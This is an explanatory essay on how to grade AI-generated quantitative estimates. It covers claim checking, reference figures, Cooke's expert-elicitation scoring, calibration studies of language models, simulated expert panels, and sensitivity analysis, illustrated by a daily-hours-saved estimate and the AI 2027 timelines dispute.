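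An estimate is easier to split into claims than ordinary prose because its formula already lists the inputs. In prose, a fact-checker has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that two ways of splitting the same text produce different scores. Even so, splitting prose seems fairly reliable. Of 410 extracted claims checked by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), only one misstated the original text. Another 13 made no sense without their context, though, and lost context is a serious problem when grading an estimate, because a grader can't use "16% use AI" without "daily" and "at work".

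Comparing numbers is harder for language models than one might expect. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) gave models the correct evidence but altered the claims. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, caught 86% to 93% of the claims whose number had been replaced with a different value or range. It averaged 74% across all types of change, mainly because it rarely rejected claims whose number was hidden by symbols. It also rejected 22% of the unaltered, true claims.

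Aarnes and Setty then trained a much smaller model on altered claims, and it caught nearly all of them. But on a different test, which altered the evidence instead of the claim, it accepted $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million". It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which is the wrong way to check a claim about a limit.

A grader can avoid much of this by using a language model only to find the reference figure and judge whether it is for the same quantity. Once both numbers are in the same unit, ordinary arithmetic can compare them.

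### When the reference figure is wrong

Kalyan and colleagues admit that the facts in their benchmark are not always accurate. One of their model solutions estimates the number of people in the air over Europe as 6.7% of all airborne passengers, on the grounds that Europe makes up that fraction of the Earth. That is roughly Europe's share of the Earth's land, but its share of the whole surface is about 2%. A grader using the benchmark's figure would give an AI that entered the correct figure of 2% a log error of about −0.5.

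Other reference figures are estimates. Bick and colleagues asked workers to guess how many hours AI saved them and recorded the answers in brackets, the highest of which was "more than 4", so someone who would have needed five more hours gave the same answer as someone who would have needed twenty. The largest claimed savings strongly affect the average, so a grader shouldn't treat the resulting 2.17% of work hours as a measurement. A grader might use it to justify a wide tolerance for the half hour, but not to mark the half hour right or wrong.

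A reference figure can also go out of date. A grader who still used Gallup's 2025 result would mark the correct 0.16 as 60% too high. The opposite mistake is to mark an old estimate down because it differs from data published later. ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive, keeps earlier versions of many economic series, including those on its *Real-Time Population Survey* page, so a grader can look up the figure that was available when the AI answered.

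### Retrieval and judgement

An AI with a search engine can copy 16% from Gallup's website. Doing so shows it can find a figure, but not that it can sensibly estimate a quantity nobody has published, such as the half hour.

Retrieving the right figure still deserves some credit. People who rely on the estimate want the employment figure to be right, whether the AI remembered it or looked it up. Models also make mistakes even when given a source. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a document they are given. The hallucination rates of four leading developers' latest models ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Choosing Gallup's 16% over Founder Reports' 38% also takes some judgement, at least if the AI saw both and explains its choice.

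To test judgement more directly, a grader can turn off the search engine, although the model may have memorised the figure in training. A better option is to use a figure that did not exist when the AI answered. In June 2026, an AI could have found Gallup's figures of 10% for the previous August and 13% for February. Gallup's figure for August 2026 was 16%. Copying the February figure would have given the AI a log error of −0.09, while assuming that the share would rise by another three points in the next six months would have given it the correct answer. One such success could easily be luck, so the grader would need many.

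### Nobody doubted the employment figure

There was usually little doubt about the sub-quantities that have good reference figures. In the hours-saved estimate, an AI could get full marks on everything except the half-hour figure and still be badly wrong about the total.

*LLMPEDIA* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by language models, shows how misleading a score based only on checkable claims can be. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the checker could confirm fell from 94% to 56%. The share it found false stayed below 2%, and the rest were unverifiable. Even on the most obscure subjects, more than 96% of the claims it could settle were true. A grader who looked only at those claims would have noticed almost no change, although the unverifiable claims had grown to more than two-fifths of the total.

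A wrong figure is much more informative than a right one. Suppose careful AIs get the employment figure right 99% of the time, careless ones get it right 80% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. A correct figure raises the probability that the AI is careful from 50% to only 55%, while a wrong one lowers it to 5%. If an AI puts US employment at 300 million, when a single search would have corrected it, there is little reason to trust its half-hour estimate.

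Reference checks should work mainly as a filter. A grader should penalize a model heavily for getting a known figure wrong and give it little credit for getting one right, since large credits would encourage it to pad its answer with easy facts. The grader can use questions whose answers are known to measure how far carelessness about known figures predicts errors in unknown ones.

The filter depends on rejections, which is a weakness when software does the checking: VeriScore was wrong about a third of the claims it rejected. Someone should review each rejection before the AI loses marks for it, and people seem to be better at this than at checking claims from scratch. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check claims in their own fields. Some of the claims had known answers, and most of those contained planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the claims with known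 answers correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers, they judged 90.9% correctly.

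## What can be done about sub-quantities that have no known figure?

No survey or experiment gives a trustworthy figure for the half hour that each user supposedly saves per day, so a grader can't mark it by looking it up. Engineers, volcanologists and public health officials often need numbers like this and get them through expert elicitation, a documented procedure for asking specialists what they think a quantity is and how sure they are. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces the first attempt at a standard procedure to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The Commission's experts disagreed widely, which raised the question of whom to believe.

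Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, and the expert does not. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, argue that such questions must exist wherever there is real expertise, because experts can only know about an unmeasured quantity from related measurements. For example, researchers won't poison people to measure a substance's toxicity, but toxicologists have data on other species, and an analyst can ask about those.

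For the half hour, suitable seeds might be the results of experiments that timed people doing the same kind of work with and without AI, as long as the AI being graded has not seen those results.

### Cooke's classical model

Each expert answers every question, seed or target, with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. An AI might give 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 hours for the daily saving. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

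The analyst then counts how many of the true answers to the N seed questions fell into each bin. If sₖ is the share that fell into bin k, the relative entropy

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

measures how far the shares are from the stated probabilities. It is zero when they match. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one:

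C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Suppose an AI answers ten seed questions. Three true answers fall below its 5% quantile, three between 5% and 50%, two between 50% and 95%, and two above 95%. Five of the ten are outside its 90% ranges, when only one should be. Then

I = 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.05) ≈ 0.531

The test statistic is 20 × 0.531 = 10.62, and the calibration score is 0.014. An AI with accurate probabilities would score this low only about once in 70 attempts. The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, which occurs when the seeds are split one, four, four and one.

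The score depends only on which bin the true value falls into, so missing a range by 1% lowers the score as much as missing it by a factor of 1,000. It also barely penalises ranges that are too wide. If all ten true values fall inside the 90% ranges, five on each side of the median, the score is still 0.55.

The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. Within each bin, the analyst spreads the expert's probability evenly. If rₖ is the fraction of the extended interval that bin k takes up, the information in one answer is

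Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

and the information score is the average over the questions. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off, α:

w = C × information score if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst then scores this average on the seed questions, as if it came from another expert, and picks the cut-off α that gives it the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke proved that, with a cut-off and a large number of questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating their true beliefs.

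In practice, calibration affects the weight much more than information does. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. If the AI with a calibration score of 0.014 were three times as informative as a panel member with a calibration score of 0.83, it would get only about a twentieth of that member's weight.

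Colson and Cooke describe a study with a target much like the half hour. In 2012, Rothlisberger and colleagues asked what fishing and other uses of the Great Lakes would have been worth if ships had never brought in invasive species. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about catches, fishing trips and water costs in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. The best calibration score was 0.45 and the worst was about two in a billion. Only two experts received any weight. Their weighted average scored 0.93, while an equal-weight average of all nine scored 0.044. The two averages gave similar medians for the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider.

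### Do performance weights justify the effort?

Experts' calibration scores are a good reason not to rely on credentials. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In other studies they review, experts' ratings of each other reflected experience and publications but not performance.

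It is less clear that weighting experts by their scores beats a simple average. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, though their 2018 article counts 31. However, this comparison gives performance weights an advantage because it tests them on the same seeds used to set them.

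A fairer test sets the weights with 80% of the seeds and compares the performance-weighted and equal-weighted averages on the rest. On these held-out seeds, the calibration score for performance weights was about 75% of the score for equal weights, but their information score was about double. The product of the two scores was higher for performance weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weights had the higher product in 42 of them, although their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

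On fresh questions, performance weights do better because they give narrower ranges, though their calibration is somewhat worse. Someone who cares mainly about not being surprised might prefer the equal-weight average, which needs no seeds and never had a calibration score below 0.04 in the 33 studies. Cooke and Goossens say most studies take one to three person-months, part of which is spent developing seeds. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) cites other critics, who object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule and that a different set of seeds can produce quite different weights. The second objection has some force. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the weights of seven experts swung between 0 and 1 depending on which three of the 16 seeds were dropped.

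Seed questions are less of a burden with AI because a model can answer hundreds in minutes. The main difficulty is finding questions whose answers it has not seen. A grader with a single AI also has no panel to weight, and only needs to know whether the AI's performance on the seeds predicts its performance on the half hour.

### Does skill on seeds carry over?

Cooke and colleagues tested whether some experts are consistently better than others or only luckier. For each of 49 studies, they created 1,000 artificial panels by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the experts. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three studies. It did so in 20. Experts who did well on some seed questions therefore tended to do well on others.

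Few researchers have been able to test whether skill on seed questions carries over to the targets. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the targets in only two of the 45 studies in the older Delft database, and in none of the 33 newer ones. In one of the two, managers and risk analysts at a Dutch property investor answered 16 seed questions about office rents in large cities, and the targets were rents for the firm's own buildings. On the seeds, the performance-weighted average had a calibration score of 0.33 and the equal-weight average 0.056. When the actual rents became known a year later and Cooke and Goossens added them to the calculation, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005. Skill on the seeds did carry over to the targets, but both sets of questions were about Dutch office rents, and this is a single study.

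Skill carries over much less well between unrelated questions. In a 1988 study by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, experts' performance on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, did not predict their performance in their own field. Even seed questions from the right field can be poor tests. In a study of space debris, experts estimated how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. They assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random, so the questions tested knowledge that nobody had.

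Seeds that resemble the target also tend to resemble each other, which breaks the chi-square test's assumption of independence. Suppose ten seeds cover the time AI saves in ten industries, and a new model makes everyone faster than expected. The true answers will all be higher than the AI estimated, and a well-calibrated AI could fail the test because of that one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

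The correction can change a score substantially. If the AI in the example had the same pattern of misses over 20 seeds, its calibration score would be 0.0001, or about 0.005 if those seeds were equivalent to only 12 independent ones. When every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25 on Calleo's measure, no number of seeds is equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones.

An AI may have memorised the answers to the seeds, as it may have memorised a reference figure. Colson and Cooke advise taking seeds for human experts from forthcoming reports, unpublished data or unusual subgroups of existing data, and researchers who test models have adopted similar solutions.

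*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) filtered public datasets by up to three randomly chosen conditions to get quantities such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. It kept a subgroup only if its average differed from the overall average by at least 5%, so a model could not get the exact answer by recalling a well-known statistic. The estimates from OpenAI's o4-mini were closer to the truth than estimates from five randomly drawn records in 37% of the labour-market questions, 51% of the finance questions and 74% of the health questions. Across the six models tested, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

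### How often models' ranges contain the truth

Several other studies have asked models for ranges and counted how many contained the true answer. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly small, inexpensive models on Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on unpublished health, personality and labour statistics that the researchers had calculated from raw data.

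Two other studies tested models on answers that appeared after their training data ended. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, drew 1,000 numerical questions from such later news and let the models search an archive of earlier articles. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics experiments and compared their forecasts with the later results. *Predictive Credit* (2026) reports forecasts of experimental results on OpenML, a platform for machine-learning data.

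| Study | Questions | Stated confidence | Ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi questions | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Statistics for subgroups | 95% | 9–44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Numbers in later news | 90% | 62–79% |
| *Predictive Credit* | Machine-learning results | 80% | 46–54% |
| Vivalt | Effects in economics experiments | 80% | About 80% |

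In the Fermi results, models did not widen their ranges enough when asked for more certainty. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the truth 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges 64%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it uses only part of the range of plausible values, leaving out the tails.

Vivalt's result is much better. One explanation is that models have improved. Vivalt tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, and in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer. But the questions also differed. The models in Vivalt's study read detailed study plans, and the effects they forecast mostly fell within a fairly small range, so a sensible default range was easier to find. *Predictive Credit* came out at about the same time as Vivalt's paper and reports severe overconfidence, which suggests a grader shouldn't assume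 that good calibration in one field extends to another.

Vivalt's questions are the closest of the five to the half-hour daily saving, because both concern the difference between what happened with an intervention and what would have happened without it. If an AI's ranges held up on many unpublished experiments about working time, a grader would have some reason to trust its range for the daily saving. That reason would be weaker if the experiments shared METR's problem, which was that developers held back the tasks where AI would have helped them most.

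Calibration also gets worse as numbers get bigger. In Qin and Andriushchenko's study, most models' 90% ranges contained the correct answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most models fell below 65%. A grader should therefore be wary of an AI's direct range for a total in the billions. It is probably better to ask for a range on the daily saving and calculate the effect on the total.

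If a model's ranges are too narrow by a consistent amount, an analyst can use seeds to widen them. In the method that Hobor and colleagues used, the analyst divides the distance between each seed's estimate and its true value by the width of the stated range. To get 90% ranges, the analyst finds the value q that about 90% of these ratios do not exceed, then replaces each new range with the estimate plus or minus q times the range's width. Suppose q is 1.5 and an AI estimates a daily saving of 0.5 hours, with a range of 0.4 to 0.6. The width is 0.2, so the corrected range is 0.2 to 0.8.

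This technique, called conformal prediction, brought most of the models' ranges close to the intended 95% coverage. But its guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means roughly that no one could tell if the seeds and the target were swapped. The half hour fails that condition almost by definition, because an analyst can only use questions with known answers as seeds. Conformal prediction therefore relies on the same untested inference from seeds to targets as the classical model.

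### Panels of simulated experts

Some researchers already use AI models in place of the experts. Quantitative AI risk models break a danger into parts, much as a Fermi estimate does. A ransomware model, for example, might multiply the number of criminal groups, the attacks each one attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Many of these parts have no known figure, especially when the question is how much AI will increase them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists simulated experts as a possible way to replace or supplement human ones, because few people understand both AI development and the field at risk, and their time is expensive.

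The panels usually follow an existing protocol for human experts. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons independently, read an anonymous summary, and revise. In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), they first judge alone, then try to agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also has two rounds, but averages the final answers without requiring agreement. Experts give, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the first two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses these steps to reduce overconfidence, and runs one Delphi study with people and another with models. None of these protocols requires seed questions, so they can make an estimate more careful without showing whether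 it is any good.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper associated with the nonprofit SaferAI, compared simulated and human experts on a ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the people did, which might reflect real agreement or just a lack of diversity. Their answers were also less coherent. The risk should rise with the difficulty of the hardest task an AI can do, and it rose steadily in the human estimates, but the simulated experts' estimates sometimes implied that it fell. A grader can catch this kind of error without knowing the true values.

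*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) included something like seeds. In each panel, one model played five experts with different backgrounds and predicted how often a given AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The two frontier models' predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the other agents' average. The panels were much worse at judging the uncertainty of their estimates. The experts' plausible ranges contained the truth only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

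Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with human experts on questions that had no known answer. The panels were close to the human medians on most probabilities but further away on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and on the distant future. For ice-sheet melt by 2050 under high warming, both panels' medians were about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, roughly half the human figure of 120. Agreement with people is modest evidence, because many of Cooke's experts failed on their seed questions. On one set of questions, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, and GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.

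In one case, the written reasons showed why both panels had given surprisingly low figures for the size of a ransom. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and four of the five experts in each panel had started from the product, $165,000. The question was meant to cover only cases where the victim pays. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A calibration score would have shown that the original answers were poor, but not that the question was ambiguous.

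Having one model play different experts adds little independence. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while estimates from the same expert played by different models differed by 4.8. After the experts read a summary of each other's views, the first difference fell to 0.5 points and the second to 4.4. Five copies of one model can therefore converge on an answer without any new evidence for it.

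Cooke's idea can help more when the panel consists of different models. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted seven models by their performance on seed questions, using a logarithmic score in place of Cooke's formula. On a hard multiple-choice benchmark, the weighted panel got 87.8% right, compared with 83.8% for an equal-weight average. The best single model got 88.0%, so the weights mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. The seed and test questions came from the same subjects of the same benchmark, so this was a much easier test than using performance on known figures to weight estimates of an unknown one.

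### Scoring agreement with other forecasters

Seed questions measure how far to trust an AI's answers to similar questions in general, so they can't show that its estimate of half an hour is better than the quarter of an hour it might give on another attempt. In 2021, Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, which scores answers to the unanswerable question itself. Each forecaster predicts what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and the score depends on how close the prediction is to that group's median. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, a forecaster's best prediction is usually their own honest estimate.

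The method rewards shared mistakes. Suppose a panel reads the surveys and settles on half an hour when the true saving is six minutes. An AI that repeats the survey figure gets a perfect score. One that gives weight to METR's evidence of overestimation and answers six minutes gets a log error of −0.70 against the panel, so it would score better by reporting half an hour even if it had worked out the right answer.

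A panel of copies of the AI would be especially bad, since each copy could very easily predict the others' answers. Human forecasters with strong records on seed questions would be better, although they would probably have read the same surveys.

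## How does sensitivity analysis show which parts matter?

Sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in a total among the inputs that cause it. A grader can then save the work of seed questions and forecaster panels for the inputs that contribute most, instead of wasting it on the number of working days in a year. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the total is. An AI that answers "2.9 billion hours, give or take a factor of five" has given the result of an uncertainty analysis. If it adds that nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the half hour, it has also given the result of a sensitivity analysis.

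### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest method, the grader moves one input at a time to the low and high ends of its plausible range, keeps the others at their central values, and records the total each time.

Sensitivity analysis requires a range for each input. Suppose the log errors in the hours-saved estimate have standard deviations of 0.01 for employment, 0.05 for the share of daily users, 0.03 for working days and 0.4 for the daily saving. These figures are judgements. They are small for the three inputs that a grader can check and large for the daily saving, which nobody can check. If the log errors are normally distributed, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the centre.

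| Sub-quantity | Central value | 90% range | Total (billion hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people | 160 million | 154–166 million | 2.8–3.1 |
| Share using AI daily | 0.16 | 0.13–0.19 | 2.4–3.6 |
| Working days | 230 | 205–258 | 2.6–3.3 |
| Hours saved per day | 0.5 | 0.11–2.3 | 0.6–13.4 |

An average saving of 2.3 hours a day is hard to believe, but a range that is symmetrical on the log scale and starts at about six minutes has to extend that high. The variance shares show that the exact choice of range matters little.

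### Variance shares in a product

In a product, the variances of independent log errors add up. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of the i-th log error, the variance share of that input is

sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

For the hours-saved estimate, the variances are 0.0001, 0.0025, 0.0009 and 0.16, which add up to 0.1635. The daily saving accounts for 98% of this total, the share of daily users for 1.5%, working days for 0.6% and employment for 0.06%. Squaring increases the imbalance. The standard deviation of the daily saving is eight times that of the share of daily users, but its variance is 64 times as large. Even with a narrower 90% range of six minutes to an hour, the daily saving would still account for 96% of the total variance.

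The total's 90% range is 0.6 to 13.6 billion hours. Even if the AI got the other three inputs exactly right, the range would still be 0.6 to 13.4 billion. A grader who confirms those three inputs therefore learns almost nothing about whether the total is accurate.

These shares assume independent errors. If the errors in the share of daily users and the daily saving had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same workers exaggerate both, the total variance would rise to 0.1835. About 11% of it would come from the correlation between the two errors, and the grader could not assign that part to either input alone.

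### Weighting the marks

A grader can weight the mark for each sub-quantity by its share of the variance. Suppose one AI gets full marks for the three known figures but only 0.2 out of 1 for the half hour, because it gave no evidence and did badly on seed questions. A second AI gets 0.5 for each known figure and 0.8 for the half hour. The first AI scores higher with equal weights, 0.80 to 0.58, but the second scores higher with variance weights, 0.79 to 0.22.

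If the grader cannot assess the half hour, three correct figures earn 0.75 with equal weights and 0.02 with variance weights. The other 0.98 is unknown, so the grader should report a range from 0.02 to 1. That range isn't very informative, but a score of 0.75 would be misleading.

Variance weights penalise large mistakes too lightly when the input is easy to get right. They reflect how wrong an input is likely to be, so an AI that put US employment at 300 million would lose at most 0.06% of the marks, even though the mistake would nearly double its total. A better method would use variance shares to limit the credit for correct figures, and penalise wrong figures according to the log error they add to the total.

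### When inputs interact

Variance shares are simple for the hours-saved formula because logarithms turn a product into a sum. In other formulas, the inputs interact, meaning the effect of changing one depends on the value of another. One example is the forecast of whether a treaty collapses, p × a + (1 − p) × b, where p is the probability that the government changes, and a and b are the probabilities of collapse with and without a change. Suppose the forecaster knows nothing about any of them, so each could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If all three start at 0.5, moving p from 0 to 1 leaves the answer at 0.5, because a and b are equal. Varying one input at a time therefore suggests that p is irrelevant. But if a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the same change in p moves the answer from 0.1 to 0.9.

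Global methods avoid this mistake by varying the inputs together, often with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then divide up the variance with Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a total Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

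The top line measures how much the average of Y moves as Xᵢ changes, where the average is over all the other inputs. The total-effect index also counts the interactions that involve Xᵢ:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | every input except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total-effect index of an input is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew all the other inputs. In the treaty example, p has a first-order index of 0 and a total-effect index of 25%, while a and b each have a first-order index of 37.5% and a total-effect index of 50%. When the estimate is a sum of independent inputs, both indices equal the input's share of the variance. The same holds for a product of independent inputs on the log scale, where it becomes a sum.

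When there are many inputs, varying one at a time misses most of the possible combinations. Saltelli and colleagues picture the combinations of three inputs as a cube. Varying one input at a time tests only points within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the method tests only points along a few lines within it.

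Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. Of these, 34% varied one input at a time, 41% used global methods, and the rest used an unclear method or did no sensitivity analysis. The review's summary table gives 42% and 58% for the first two groups, apparently because it leaves out the unclear cases. Varying one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, but the reviewers could confirm linearity in fewer than a tenth of the models.

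Ignorance of statistics explains only part of this. When only one input moves, the cause of the change in the total is obvious. Varying every input honestly can also produce a range too wide to be useful. The economist Edward Leamer suggested that this may tempt modellers to adjust the input ranges until the result looks better.

### What it is worth to learn one input exactly

An input's first-order index is also the average fraction by which the variance would fall if someone learned that input exactly. Learning the daily saving would shrink the 90% range for the total to a factor of 1.25 either way. If the saving turned out to be half an hour, for example, the range would be 2.4 to 3.7 billion hours. Learning the exact share of daily users would leave the range at 0.6 to 13.5 billion hours.

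Learning an input is useful only if someone might act differently as a result. In decision analysis, the value of information is the expected gain from learning a quantity before making a choice. Suppose an AI subscription saves a worker either six minutes or an hour a day, with equal probability, and its daily cost to the employer equals 15 minutes of the worker's time. The average saving is 33 minutes, so an employer who buys without knowing the saving gains 18 minutes a day on average. An employer who learned the saving first would buy only if it was an hour, gaining 45 minutes half the time, or 22.5 on average. The information is therefore worth 4.5 minutes per worker per day.

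If the subscription cost only three minutes, the employer would buy it in either case. The information would then be worth nothing, even though the saving would be just as uncertain. A grader who knows what decision an estimate is for could weight the marks by the value of information. Otherwise, variance shares are a reasonable default.

### Why ranges have to be carried through

An AI could give a careful range for each input and still multiply only the central values. Fermi's other famous question, from 1950, shows how badly this can go wrong. He asked why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle largely comes from treating very uncertain inputs as if they were known.

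Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the probability that a civilisation arises at any given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the central values, 0.1 each, gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

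Every range here is centred correctly, and the average across the random draws is still 100 civilisations, because the average of a product of independent inputs is the product of their averages. But a few draws with enormous numbers of civilisations pull that average far above the median, which is only about nine. About a quarter of the draws give fewer than one.

Sandberg and colleagues also collected dozens of published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations. Most had come from multiplying single values for seven factors, and 64% of the totals were above 100. They then built new estimates by picking a value for each factor at random from the published ones, and 30% of the new estimates were below one. A grader could do the same with several AIs' answers, for instance by combining one AI's employment figure with another's daily saving. The resulting range would be too narrow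 if the AIs made the same mistakes.

Carrying the ranges through also shows that 2.9 billion hours is the median estimate. There is about a one in eight chance that the true total is below one billion. The average is 4.5 billion, because the possible values extend much further above the median than below it. Someone adding up the expected benefits of AI would want the average, which the AI's simple multiplication does not provide.

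### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI becoming superhuman in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the model behind that date. The model predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, which is an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

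The simpler of their two methods extrapolates AI's time horizon, a measure developed by METR. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes. That was the starting point, and the central estimate was that the horizon would double every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of work. The forecasters gave a probability of 40% to 45% to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that version, n doublings take

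4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n is, the answer never exceeds 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticised this property in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and described a test in which a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, while the median moved from 2027 to 2035.

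Arithmetic explains why the two versions responded so differently. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of work takes about 16 doublings, and starting from 15 nanoseconds takes about 52. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the first path takes 37 months and the second takes 45. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, they take 73 and 234 months. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the nanosecond start therefore delays the superhuman coder by eight months in the accelerating version and by 13 years in the steady one. The accelerating version largely determined where the forecast peaked, but not the whole distribution.

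The answer is far more sensitive to the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last than to the starting horizon. If each doubling were 5% shorter instead, reaching the ten-year horizon from 15 minutes would take 51 months rather than 37. That adds more time than dividing the starting horizon by 60 billion. But the original model gave neither assumption a range, so a sensitivity analysis that used the model's own ranges would have given both a variance share of zero.

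When Lifland added a range for the 10% rate in May 2025, the median moved by only a month. The rate may still matter, because a range centred on the same value can widen a forecast without moving its median much.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December, accepted the algebra but disputed the test. It argued that doublings get faster because AI becomes more capable, so an AI with a nanosecond horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, and changing the horizon alone is unrealistic. This is a fair objection to varying one input at a time when the inputs depend on each other. But the original formula didn't link the horizon to the doubling time, so a user who changed one had no warning that the other should change too.

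The forecasters fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, along with a few they found themselves. These corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing a single coding error accounted for nine months of the delay.

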